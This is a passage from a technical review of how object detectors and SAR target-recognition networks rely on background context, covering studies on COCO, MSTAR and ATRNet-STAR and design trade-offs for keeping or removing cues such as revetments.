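Unaltered photographs avoid the pasting problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues divided 36,335 objects in ordinary COCO pictures into fifths according to how usual their setting was. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least usual fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most usual fifth. The researchers suggest that detectors learn very specific expectations for familiar scenes and do worse when an object only partly fits them. But the fifths contain different kinds of objects, so crowding or small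 size might explain some of the difference. Detectors missed more objects in unusual settings both in the pasted pictures, which keep the object the same, and in the ordinary ones, which keep the scene natural.

As a remedy, the team retrained one detector, YOLO26, on COCO plus about 11,000 altered images. Adding pictures with swapped backgrounds raised its average precision on ordinary photographs from 0.877 to 0.899 and increased the number of detections by 36%. The team also reports a lower miss rate, but this equals one minus the average precision for every version of the detector, so it isn't separate evidence.

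Retraining helped only a little on swapped backgrounds, where the original detector kept 34.6% of its normal average precision and the retrained one kept 38.5%. The study also reports a gain of 11.3 points on types of change that the detector hadn't trained on, but this compares the retrained detector's average over four tests with the original's average over five. On the same four tests, the retrained detector scores 0.879 and the original 0.872, a gain of less than one point.

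### Objects in unusual company

A launcher can be in an ordinary place but without the radar van that normally accompanies it. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, studied this problem in everyday photographs. They calculated the NPMI for every pair of COCO's 80 object types, so that a toaster and a microwave count as a typical pair and a toaster and a car as an atypical one. For each type, they then compared photographs where it appears with the objects most typical for it to photographs where it appears with the least typical ones.

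Models from five families all scored higher, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points, when objects appeared alongside the things they usually appear with. The families included specialized detectors, detectors that accept written descriptions, and large models trained on images and text. Their scores use different measures, so we can't use the gaps to rank the families. Within families, size helped, since a larger version of the detector Co-DINO had a gap of 5.4 points and a smaller one 9.5. More training data didn't necessarily help. CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, had a gap of 9.5 points, while OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion, had a gap of 11.0.

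Photographs with odd combinations of objects could be harder for other reasons, so the team built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 computer-generated scenes in which they controlled the number and type of accompanying objects. With no accompanying objects, a version of the image model DINOv3 retrained on COCO scored 91.3 on typical scenes and 92.0 on atypical ones. With four, it scored 88.6 on typical scenes and 48.0 on atypical ones. A Co-DINO detector lost much less, falling from 87.9 to 77.3 on atypical scenes. DINOv3 lists the objects in the whole image without locating them, which may make it more vulnerable to atypical context than a detector that has to place a box around each object.

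On an earlier version of the benchmark, people named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO's training photographs. DINOv3's rate fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Since people could still recognize the objects, poor image generation can't explain most of DINOv3's drop.

Gairola and colleagues also tried changing the training pictures. Earlier methods paste cutout objects into training images, usually choosing the types at random. The team's method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, favors types that rarely appear with the largest object already in the image. The chance of choosing a type is proportional to

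e^(3.5 × *A*), where *A* = (1 − NPMI)/2

A type with an NPMI of −0.43 is therefore about nine times as likely to be chosen as one with an NPMI of 0.82. The team used this selection method late in training, along with a small number of generated scenes, and averaged the resulting network with the earlier one.

| Model and training | Gap on real photographs | Gap on generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
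| Co-DINO, standard | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Co-DINO, ordinary pasting | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Co-DINO, pasting with the new sampling | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| DINOv3, standard | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| DINOv3, ordinary pasting | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| DINOv3, pasting with the new sampling | 3.9 | −0.8 |

X-Paste, an ordinary pasting method, had already closed most of the gap on generated scenes. The new sampling closed it a little further and slightly raised overall accuracy. On real photographs, the Co-DINO detector's gap hardly changed. Some of the improvement on generated scenes may come from training on images in the same style, since the same generator produced the extra training scenes and the benchmark, although the two shared no images.

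A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Mosaic, a method that stitches several training images together, reduced Co-DINO's gap on real photographs to 6.4 points, but it did so by lowering both scores, from 53.2 to 46.1 in typical company and from 44.0 to 39.7 in atypical company.

### From everyday photographs to dispersed aircraft

Both studies use ordinary scenes, mostly from ground level, so their percentages don't apply directly to overhead imagery. But the cause of the problem carries over, because overhead detectors also have wide receptive fields and their training rewards any feature that predicts the label. For example, the missile detector that Cannaday and colleagues trained on satellite images seems to have relied partly on launch pads.

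Detection networks may depend more on context when objects are small, because a tank that covers a few dozen pixels offers little detail of its own. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced backgrounds with a blurry random pattern, the share of objects with any matching box fell by 8.4% overall but by 22.0% for small objects. However, they describe the effect of natural backgrounds as more even across sizes.

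Other differences could weaken the effect. An aircraft on a highway is still on a long strip of pavement, which may look much like a taxiway from above. That is a milder change than many of the swaps in ContextShift, where backgrounds of moderate NPMI reduced the share of objects with a matching box by only 3.6%. A missile launcher parked under trees is a harder case, but branches may also hide it, so a miss wouldn't necessarily be due to the unfamiliar setting.

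The detector may also mislabel an object instead of missing it. If it has learned to separate ships from vehicles by whether water surrounds them, as Li and colleagues recommend, it could label a small boat on a trailer as a truck. A detector could likewise label an aircraft on a road as a large vehicle, because large vehicles are what usually occupy roads in the training images. The studies of everyday objects found mainly missed detections, but an overhead detector chooses among fewer categories, some of which look alike from above.

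If misses do dominate, a dispersal could be hard to notice from the detector's output. The detector would report fewer aircraft without producing more false alarms, just as it would if the aircraft had left the region. To tell the two apart before a war, testers would need images of aircraft on roads and in other unusual places, and would have to calculate recall for those images separately. They could make some of these images by pasting aircraft into overhead images at the correct scale, with shadows that match the sun, but they would still need real images to check that the detector wasn't reacting to the pasting.

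## Radar benchmarks in which the background gives away the vehicle

The grass around each vehicle in the MSTAR radar images predicts the vehicle's type, but only because of how the test crews took the pictures. Researchers have warned about this since 2004, yet more than half of the studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR (Liu, Li and colleagues, *ATRNet-STAR*, 2025).

### How the grass became a label

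The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US Air Force's research laboratory collected the MSTAR dataset with an airborne radar. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, place the first collection near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and the second at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. In the standard test, a network must distinguish ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armored carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image chip is 128 pixels wide, or about 39 meters of ground, with a vehicle 6 to 10 meters long in the center.

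Researchers train on 3,671 chips from a radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on 3,203 chips taken at 15 degrees. All the public chips at these two angles come from a single scene in each collection. A test chip therefore shows the same field as the training chips of that vehicle, from an angle only 2 degrees shallower.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the radar echo from flat grass depends on its height, density and water content, even if the grass looks uniform to a person. If a vehicle stayed on one spot for the radar passes at both angles, its patch of grass would keep nearly the same brightness and texture, while another vehicle's patch would look slightly different. A network could then learn to identify vehicles by their patches. Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle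 Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the collection details that might confirm this explanation aren't public. However, Schumacher and Rosenbach reported in 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images have identical clutter, as we would expect if the explanation were right.

The cue can also affect the simpler task of separating vehicles from clutter. Wise and her colleagues built a set of exercises from MSTAR for recognizers that keep learning during use. They told users not to exploit the site, time or coordinates in the file headers, but assumed that it didn't matter which collection an image came from. The vehicles came from both Alabama and Florida, while the clutter images came only from Alabama. A network given all these images could learn that images of Florida ground always contain an object, even without reading the headers.

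Image processing can add another cue. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the display versions of MSTAR images, which many researchers use. At a viewing angle of 30 degrees, the ground around the BRDM-2, a wheeled scout car, was much brighter than the ground around a 2S1 howitzer. A network scored 97.2% on three vehicle types, but 65.3% after the team evened out the contrast of the test images. Evening out the training images too brought the score to 88.5%. The network had probably learned that a bright background meant a BRDM-2. However, the adjustment also altered the vehicles' pixels, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

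If software scales each chip to its brightest point, a vehicle with a strong echo makes the grass around it look darker, so the background can carry information about the vehicle. That information remains in the grass when an experiment hides the vehicle after scaling.

### Relying on the background

Two claims about such data are easy to confuse. The first is that the background holds enough information to identify the vehicle in this collection, which researchers test by training and testing a network on chips with the vehicle hidden. The second is that a network given the whole chip relies on the background. It might not, because the vehicle is also visible. To test reliance, researchers have to train a network on whole chips and then examine what it used, for instance by changing the background.

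Schumacher and Rosenbach compared MSTAR with radar images of vehicles that the British company QinetiQ recorded in 2001. The QinetiQ images were more realistic, with off-center vehicles and stronger clutter. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several recognition methods had reached high scores on MSTAR by using the shared clutter, and they warned against expecting the same scores in real conditions. The problem existed years before deep networks became common in the field.

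In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR chips, then blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow or the clutter in the test images to measure directly how much the network relied on each.

| Visible in the test image | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
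| Clutter and shadow | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely by vehicle type. The network recognized the BTR-70, a wheeled armored carrier, in 70% of images from the clutter alone and in only 6% from the vehicle alone. It recognized the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. It labeled 97% of the ZIL-131 trucks correctly from clutter, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may default to "ZIL-131" when it is uncertain.

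These figures probably exaggerate the network's reliance on clutter, because it had never seen a chip with a large black area. Heiligers and Huizing, whose 2018 study Shaya summarizes, reached 97.2% with vehicle-only images, so the vehicle's own pixels contain nearly all the information a network needs. Belloni's network scored 34% on such images partly because they were unfamiliar and partly because it had also learned to use the clutter.

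Replacing the clutter with other real clutter avoids the black areas. Geng and colleagues cut the vehicles and their shadows out of MSTAR chips and put them on ground from elsewhere in the collection, including roads, trees and parking lots. According to Shaya, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when the researchers swapped the clutter only in the test images. This is better evidence that the networks relied on the original grass, though some of the new ground was also harder to separate from a vehicle. The networks still scored at least five times chance, so they must have learned a good deal about the vehicles too.

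### Dividing the credit

Li and colleagues wanted a single figure for how much each region contributed. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the clutter (*C*), the target vehicle (*T*) and its shadow (*S*). Someone could reveal these regions in six different orders, and a region's credit is the average rise in the network's score when it appears. For clutter:

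credit = ⅓[*v*(*C*) − *v*(∅)] + ⅙[*v*(*CT*) − *v*(*T*)] + ⅙[*v*(*CS*) − *v*(*S*)] + ⅓[*v*(*CTS*) − *v*(*TS*)]

Here *v* is the score with only the listed regions visible, and ∅ means that none are. The accuracies from Belloni's experiment can serve as an example, assuming 10% for a chip with everything hidden:

⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33 points

The same calculation attributes 41.5 points to the vehicle and 13.5 to the shadow. Clutter therefore accounts for about 38% of the 88-point total, the vehicle for 47% and the shadow for 15%.

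Li and colleagues applied the method to eight networks trained on whole MSTAR chips, using each network's internal score for the correct type. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and in four networks it received more than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, and the largest share for clutter, so high accuracy did not show that a network had learned the vehicles. The method fills hidden regions with faint noise, so the objection to the black areas applies here too.

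To find out what the networks were using in the clutter, the team randomly rescaled its brightness in each image so that every type of vehicle was between 11 and 14 decibels brighter than its surroundings, or about 3.5 to 5 times as bright. Clutter's share of the credit fell, so brightness had been part of the cue. But the largest networks still used the clutter. They were probably using the texture of the grass, because rescaling leaves the pattern of bright and dark points intact.

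### Recognition with the vehicle blanked out

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, which they criticized for its link between target and background. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory and woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. The published total of 194,324 images counts each chip twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 separate chips. Shaya examined whether the greater variety had removed the shortcut.

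Shaya placed a square of fixed size over the vehicle in each chip, then blacked out everything inside it for background-only input and everything outside it for target-only input. For each kind of input, Shaya trained a new network to identify the vehicle and tested it on the same kind, so the black areas were familiar to the network at test time. The background-only scores therefore measure how well a network can identify the vehicle from the background alone, but they don't directly measure how much a network trained on full chips relies on the background.

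Several controls make those scores more trustworthy. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so its size couldn't reveal whether it hid a small car or a bus. Shaya adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so a bright vehicle couldn't darken the grass around it. Because ATRNet-STAR's vehicles aren't centered, Shaya also tested a network given only the square's position. It scored 5.2%, against 2.5% for guessing among 40 types, so position explains very little. Shaya ran every experiment three times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting point and the order of its training images. The background-only scores varied by about one percentage point or less. That rules out a lucky run, but not the effect of any peculiarities in the collection, which all three runs shared.

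The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table also includes SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images.

| Test | Network | Whole chip | Background only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 types | ConvNeXt-Small | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| MSTAR, 10 types | SARATR-X | 99.1% | 79.2% | – |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | ConvNeXt-Small | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
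| ATRNet-STAR, random split | SARATR-X | 91.3% | 67.5% | – |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | ConvNeXt-Small | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | SARATR-X | 16.8% | 6.0% | 26.1% |

On MSTAR, a blank square 96 pixels wide covered the vehicle and left only a border of ground about 5 meters wide. The network identified 73.3% of the vehicles from that border, compared with 10% by chance. A 64-pixel square exposed more of the ground near the vehicle but raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so most of the information can't have come from the ground right next to the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch was right 39.9% of the time when given only the outermost 8 pixels.

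The background was just as revealing in ATRNet-STAR, where the network reached 63.3% without the vehicle. Liu and colleagues assigned 70% of the chips at random to training and the rest to testing, which helps to explain this result. They also acknowledge that cost and time kept them from moving the vehicles often. The drone recorded each view in four polarizations (orientations of the radar wave), and each became a separate chip. If the random draw treated these chips independently, about 65% of the test chips had at least one counterpart among the chips Shaya used for training, showing the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle. Shaya avoided making new random splits because they would put near-duplicate neighboring views in both training and testing, but kept the official split, which has the same problem.

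The target-only scores also need care because a square around a vehicle contains a lot of ground. On MSTAR, the square was 64 pixels, or about 19 meters, wide, and a vehicle 7 meters long and 3 meters wide fills only about 6% of it. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf raised the same objection to earlier papers that cropped the chips to remove the background. Heiligers and Huizing traced the vehicle's outline, so their 97.2% is stronger evidence that the vehicle alone is enough for classification.

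### What happens in a new scene

Liu and colleagues set a harder test by training networks on the open scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and testing them in the city, the factory and the woodland. In Shaya's experiment, background-only accuracy was 75.6% on held-out images from the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones. Almost nothing the network had learned from the ground helped it in the new scenes. Some of what it had learned came from the design of the collection. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appeared on bare soil, so a network that recognized the soil could rule out the other 29.

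Whole-chip accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% in the new scenes. A network that saw only the square around the vehicle reached 30.8% there and did better in all three scenes. This comparison bears on whether the whole-chip network relied on the background, because that network saw everything the target-only network did, and the additional pixels made it less accurate.

Some of the eight points may come from the background's effect on image processing rather than from learned shortcuts. Shaya stretched the contrast of each chip according to its visible pixels, so a bright building at the edge of a whole chip would have made the vehicle darker. In target-only input, a building outside the square had no such effect.

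Most of the loss also remained when the background was hidden, with target-only accuracy falling from 94.7% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues show how buildings can cast radar shadows over a vehicle and how trees add echoes that overlap it. These effects change the image inside the vehicle's outline, so they would still affect a network that ignored everything outside it. Background shortcuts therefore don't explain the entire drop in accuracy.

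### A network that first learned from radar images

SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from broad data before engineers adapt it to a particular task. It learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden patches. One might expect such a network to focus more on vehicles than one first trained on photographs of everyday things.

Shaya found the opposite and concluded that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X was 5.9 points more accurate than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR, and it led in every run. The two networks' whole-chip scores were nearly equal, so the usual benchmark figure would not have shown the difference. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned to represent terrain texture especially well by filling in hidden patches, but hasn't tested the idea.

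These figures show that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else, but they don't show that it gives the background more weight when the vehicle is visible. In the new scenes, hiding the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a difference too small to settle the question. SARATR-X's lower whole-chip score in those scenes isn't conclusive either, because Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of network on the same scenes with different training settings and found SARATR-X ahead, 19.5% to 16.5%.

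### The viewing angle as a shortcut

Shaya also produced a shortcut unrelated to the ground by withholding some of ATRNet-STAR's training images. The remaining images showed 30 vehicle types from both 15 and 60 degrees, but another 10 types only from 15 degrees. A network trained on these images correctly identified the 10 incomplete types in just 9.0% of test images from 60 degrees. The figure was 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images from 60 degrees, so adding 60-degree images of the other 30 types had made these 10 harder to recognize.

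The network seems to have learned that an image from 60 degrees must show one of the types it had seen from that angle. It assigned 89.5% of the images of incomplete types to the 30 types with complete references, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. An analyst would have trouble noticing, because the network identified those 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time. Shaya created this gap in the references on purpose, but expects real reference libraries to have similar ones. Removing the background wouldn't help, because the viewing angle changes how the vehicle itself looks.

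### Does the background hold information about the vehicle?

Li and colleagues state that the background contains no information about the type of target, and that differences in how people collected the data create a false connection between the two. This is right about the world outside the collection, at least for vehicles that experimenters parked, because an experimenter could just as well have parked the T-72 where the BTR-70 stood. The fall in background-only accuracy from 75.6% to 6.9% supports it. The statement isn't literally true of MSTAR's images, in which a strip of grass is enough to identify most vehicles.

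One exception is the vehicle's own effect on the pixels around it. Its shadow gives an idea of its height, and Belloni and colleagues point out that radar waves bouncing between the vehicle and the ground can leave echoes outside its outline. These effects would still appear if the vehicle were moved to a new field. They may also have raised some of the ATRNet-STAR scores. At 15 degrees, a shadow is almost four times the vehicle's height, so it could extend beyond Shaya's square.

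Crews in the field prefer positions near hedges and the edges of woods, and Blacknell's radar detector used this preference. Such surroundings can make it more likely that a bright patch is a military vehicle. They should be much less useful for telling a T-62 tank from a T-72, because both crews would look for the same cover. The grass in MSTAR's images is enough to tell even these two tanks apart, which ordinary context in the field would rarely be. The main exception would be an army that sent its T-72 and T-62 units to different sectors, because location would then predict the type until the units moved.

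Neither benchmark can measure how useful a crew's choice of ground would be, because no crew chose where to put the vehicles. A low background-only score in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes therefore isn't evidence that hedges or roads would be useless as cues. Training methods that replace the clutter with blank space or noise, such as the one in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), can remove the influence of MSTAR's grass, but for the same reason, a test on MSTAR can't show whether they would also discard something useful in the field.

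Measuring the link between vehicle and background would take images from several regions, showing vehicles where their crews had put them. The labels would have to come from something other than the surroundings, such as a closer photograph or a report from the ground. If analysts had identified the vehicles partly by nearby hedges and roads, the labeled images would show a strong link whether or not one existed.

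## Deciding whether to keep, limit or remove a cue

A designer who finds that a recognizer relies on revetments has four options:

- Keep the cue as evidence, with the same weight everywhere.
- Use it only to choose where to look, and leave it out of the score that names the object.
- Re-estimate its weight for each theater.
- Remove it, so that the recognizer can't use it.

Five questions help to choose among them:

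1. Which question about the object should the cue help to answer?
2. Why should it go with the target?
3. Does the link hold in environments that supplied no training images? An environment is one set of conditions for taking images, such as a theater, season, sensor or phase of a war.
4. Can opponents or civilians change the cue cheaply?
5. What does each kind of error cost?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because the first two require only some thought, while testing a cue in a new environment requires new images. Bell and Wang found that researchers object to correlations on grounds including relevance, generalizability, harm and human-likeness. The list covers the first three but omits human-likeness, because a cue that people overlook can still be reliable.

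### Searching and identifying

Searching means choosing where to look next, and naming what is there comes later. NATO's glossary, as Geng and colleagues cite it, divides naming into "recognition" of a broad class, such as a tank, and "identification" of a type, such as a T-72.

Water narrows the search area for ships and helps identify a bright object as a vessel rather than a truck, but it doesn't help distinguish a frigate from a freighter. Similarly, revetments are a sensible place to start a search for launchers, as the invented example for Bayes' rule showed. But if a missile unit also parks its supply trucks behind revetments, a revetment has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing a launcher from a truck.

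Removing a cue can make a system miss more targets even when its F1 score improves. When Cannaday and colleagues retrained their part detectors to ignore the launch pad under a missile or launcher, the F1 score for deciding which candidate sites to keep generally rose, but the system missed more of the real sites. They point out that a search for something very rare often has to accept extra false alarms to avoid such misses.

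Hand-chosen weights that counted launch pads four times as heavily as single missiles or launchers improved the average rank of the 16 real sites from 17.9 to 15.9. But with a pad detector trained only on empty pads, the same weights worsened the average rank from 20.3 to 22.9, so it is unclear how much extra weight pads should get.

Using a cue to decide where to search also distorts what analysts learn about the cue. If they look only in revetments, every launcher they find will be in one, and it will seem from their records that all launchers are. They can avoid this by reserving some looks for objects outside revetments that resemble launchers. In the invented example, about one in 100 of those objects is a launcher, so analysts would find a few launchers in a few hundred looks.

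### A reason for the link

Ships need water to float, and crews dig revetments for protection, which are good enough reasons to go on to the next question. If the only explanation for a cue is the way someone collected the data, the designer can remove it at once. Bell and Wang describe a medical example, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to find a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Staff at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so it helped the network predict how common the disease was. A designer can reject that cue without testing the network on X-rays from another hospital. The grass in the MSTAR radar images is the same kind of cue.

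Sometimes nobody can explain a cue, as may happen with ground texture. The designer then has to rely entirely on tests in new environments.

### Stable and unstable features

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, give a formal definition. Let *Y* be the class, *X* a feature and *E* the environment. The feature is stable if

*P*(*Y* | *X*, *E*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*)

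in every environment considered. In other words, once someone knows the feature, learning where or when the image was taken adds nothing about the class. If the probability still depends on the environment, the feature is unstable.

Water is nearly stable as evidence that an object is a vessel of some kind, since few things far from shore other than vessels, oil platforms and wind turbines return a strong echo. Water is unstable as evidence of a warship, because warships make up a larger share of the vessels near a naval base than on a fishing ground. The revetment is unstable as evidence of a launcher, as the move to farm country showed.

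This definition is strict, because a change in the base rate alone makes a feature unstable, even if the feature is the vehicle's own appearance. If one candidate in 1,000 is a launcher and the likelihood ratio for being in a revetment is 40, an object in a revetment has a 3.8% probability of being a launcher. If one candidate in 100 is a launcher, the probability is 28.8%, although the likelihood ratio is the same.

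A change in the base rate requires one correction to the starting odds and leaves every cue's likelihood ratio unchanged, while a change in one cue's likelihood ratio requires a correction to that cue only. The table shows what an analyst could count in a million unlabeled candidates after each change to the invented example.

| What changed | In a bank | Looks like a launcher | Both | Launchers among "both" |
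|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,780 | 10,490 | 600 | 66.7% |
| Launchers are ten times as common | 27,800 | 14,900 | 4,198 | 95.3% |
| Farm banks are common | 200,600 | 10,490 | 2,398 | 16.7% |
| Half the launchers leave their banks | 20,380 | 10,490 | 400 | 50.0% |

Farm banks are easy to notice from the first count. If launchers left their revetments, the separate counts of banks and of launcher-like objects would barely change, but the number of objects with both features would fall by a third.

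Such counts can also be misleading. If the share of non-launchers that pass the appearance test rose from 1% to 1.44%, perhaps because of snow or a new sensor, the second count would rise to about 14,900, just as it would if launchers became ten times as common.

### Who can change the cue, and what errors cost

A cue that works in every available environment may still fail once an opponent learns that the software depends on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore list generalizing to unseen conditions and withstanding deliberate interference as separate requirements for radar target recognition.

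A navy can hide a few ships in caves or dredged slips, but it can't operate a fleet without water. Civilians can easily put more boats on the same water, which makes it a weaker cue for warships but not for vessels in general. Revetments are much easier to change. A crew can leave one empty or go without one, as North Vietnam's missile crews often did, although a crew that stays in place without one risks heavier losses. Farmers can also build similar banks for reasons unrelated to the recognizer.

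The cost of errors then sets how much evidence is enough. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed target costs *M*, acting on a candidate pays when

probability of a target > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a launcher is 99 times as bad as a wasted look, any candidate with more than a 1% chance of being a launcher is worth a look. A revetment alone gives a 3.8% chance, which is enough. If the software instead sends out reports that nobody checks, and a false report is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 90%. Even the right appearance together with a revetment gives only a 66.7% chance, so the software shouldn't report the candidate on that evidence.

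The answers support keeping water as a cue that an object on the open sea is a vessel. Near the shore, a designer should limit the cue's weight, because a rule that requires water would reject ships in dry dock. Water should play no part in deciding whether a vessel is a warship.

A revetment is a useful cue for choosing where to look. It should count toward the score for a launcher only if someone can re-estimate its ratio for each theater and keep the estimate current. If the task is to tell a launcher from trucks in the same unit, the designer should remove the cue.

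### Re-learning a cue without labels

Re-estimating a ratio normally takes confirmed launchers, which are scarce at the start of a war. Eastwood and colleagues proved that a program can sometimes re-learn how to use an unstable feature from unlabeled images. This requires a second feature that is stable, at least somewhat informative in the new environment, and independent of the first given the class. Using separate ratios for appearance and revetment in Bayes' rule relied on the same independence assumption.

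The program works as follows:

1. It uses the stable feature to give every new image a provisional label.
2. It estimates how often those labels are right for each class. Call these rates *ε*₁ for launchers and *ε*₀ for everything else.
3. It measures how often objects with the unstable feature receive the label "launcher."
4. It corrects that share for the labeling errors:

*P*(launcher | bank) = (share labeled "launcher" + *ε*₀ − 1) / (*ε*₀ + *ε*₁ − 1)

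5. It multiplies the odds from the two features and divides by the base-rate odds, which would otherwise count twice.

The correction works because labeling errors are equally common inside and outside banks. In the last row of the table, half the launchers have left their revetments. If the labels come from a pass-or-fail appearance test that passes 50% of launchers and rejects 99% of other objects, *ε*₁ is 0.50 and *ε*₀ is 0.99. Of the 20,380 objects in banks, 400 pass, or 1.96%. The formula gives (0.0196 + 0.99 − 1)/0.49, or about 2.0%, which is the true share of launchers among them. The program has therefore found the new value of a revetment without any confirmed launchers. For an object that passes, adding the appearance evidence raises the probability that it is a launcher to the correct 50%.

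The stable feature only has to predict the class better than chance, although a weaker one requires more unlabeled images. In one simulation, the stable feature was right 75% of the time. The unstable feature agreed with the class 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test because it kept relying on the unstable feature. The new method learned the reversed relation and scored 89.2%, close to the 90% possible.

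The method also scored 88.6% in a simulation that broke the independence condition. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that a looser condition is enough. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adapting to each new style added two to three percentage points. On a set of medical images, all the methods they compared did about equally well.

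### Why independence may fail in war

None of those tests included an opponent, who could break the condition on purpose. Suppose that, in the invented example, half the launchers leave their revetments and crews put 200 convincing dummies in the empty ones. The number of objects in banks that pass the appearance test would stay at 600, so the program would detect no change and still report a probability of about 67%, although only 200 of the 600 are launchers. The dummies break the condition by making non-launchers in banks look more like launchers than non-launchers elsewhere do.

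More unlabeled images wouldn't help. Eastwood and colleagues give an abstract example that can be put in military terms. Half the candidates are long trucks, half are in banks, and the two features are unrelated. In one theater, the long trucks in banks are launchers and those in the open carry cargo. In another, the reverse is true. Unlabeled images from the two theaters would look exactly alike. The method would rate banks as useless in both, even though in each theater being in a bank or in the open determines what a long truck is.

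Independence can also fail without deception. An army may keep its older launchers at permanent sites with revetments and send newer ones, which look different, into the woods. If the supposedly stable score already includes the bank, the provisional labels will favor objects in banks, so banks will seem to be good evidence when the program checks them against those labels.

Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the need for a stable predictor with accurate probabilities may be the greatest practical difficulty. Radar recognition doesn't yet have such a predictor for new scenes. In Shaya's experiments on ATRNet-STAR, even the target-only network lost most of its accuracy when the scene changed, so probabilities that matched its accuracy on familiar scenes would be far too high on new ones.

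### When removing the background pays

The same experiments allow a rough calculation of when to give up the background altogether. For Shaya's network, whole chips were 2.1 points better than target-only input on familiar scenes (96.8% against 94.7%) and 8.0 points worse on new ones (22.8% against 30.8%). If *p* is the share of images from new scenes and all errors cost the same, the two inputs are equally good when

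2.1 × (1 − *p*) = 8.0 × *p*

which gives *p* = 2.1/10.1, or about 21%. Above that share, target-only input is better.

Target-only input is better when the share of new scenes is above 20% if they are all like the factory in the test, or above 35% if they are like the woodland, where hiding the background gained only 3.9 points. If an error in a new scene counts three times as much as one in a familiar scene, the threshold is 8%.

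The 2.1-point gain may also overstate how much the background helps. It was measured on held-out chips from the training scenes, and these probably include near-duplicates of the training chips. Months later, the grass at the same place would have changed. If the gain shrank to one point, the break-even share would be 11%.

A system that can determine whether a scene is new can use the whole chip in familiar scenes and only the target in new ones. If 21% of images came from new scenes, switching inputs this way would be right about 83% of the time, compared with about 81% for either input alone.

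Even so, the system would be wrong on more than two thirds of the images from new scenes, so those should go to an analyst. Shaya recommends such a rule for viewing angles. With a fixed number of training images, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Because the radar's angle is always known, software can calculate the gap to the nearest training angle for each possible vehicle type and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A similar rule for scenes would need a measure of how unfamiliar the ground is.

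Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, decide for each image whether to use the label for the object or the label for the whole picture. They object to removing backgrounds as a general remedy, citing an earlier study in which a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly labeled nearly 75% of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong. A general-purpose detector first draws boxes around possible objects and scores how much each box looks like a complete object. A classifier then labels each box and, separately, the whole picture. The program multiplies each box's detector score by the classifier's confidence in its label and picks the box with the highest product. It uses that box's label if the product exceeds the whole-picture confidence multiplied by the highest detector score of any box, and the whole-picture label otherwise.

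In one of the paper's examples, the classifier mistook a cropped car for a plug with 46% confidence but recognized it in the whole picture with 80%. In another, it recognized a cropped apple with 99% confidence but called it a tennis ball in the whole picture with 89%. The rule picks the more confident answer, which was correct both times. The paper reports gains on photographs with both usual and unusual backgrounds. Relying on confidence is a weakness in target recognition, however, because if a network is confidently wrong about a whole chip from a new scene, that answer will override a correct but less confident one based on the vehicle alone.

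### Ways to remove a cue

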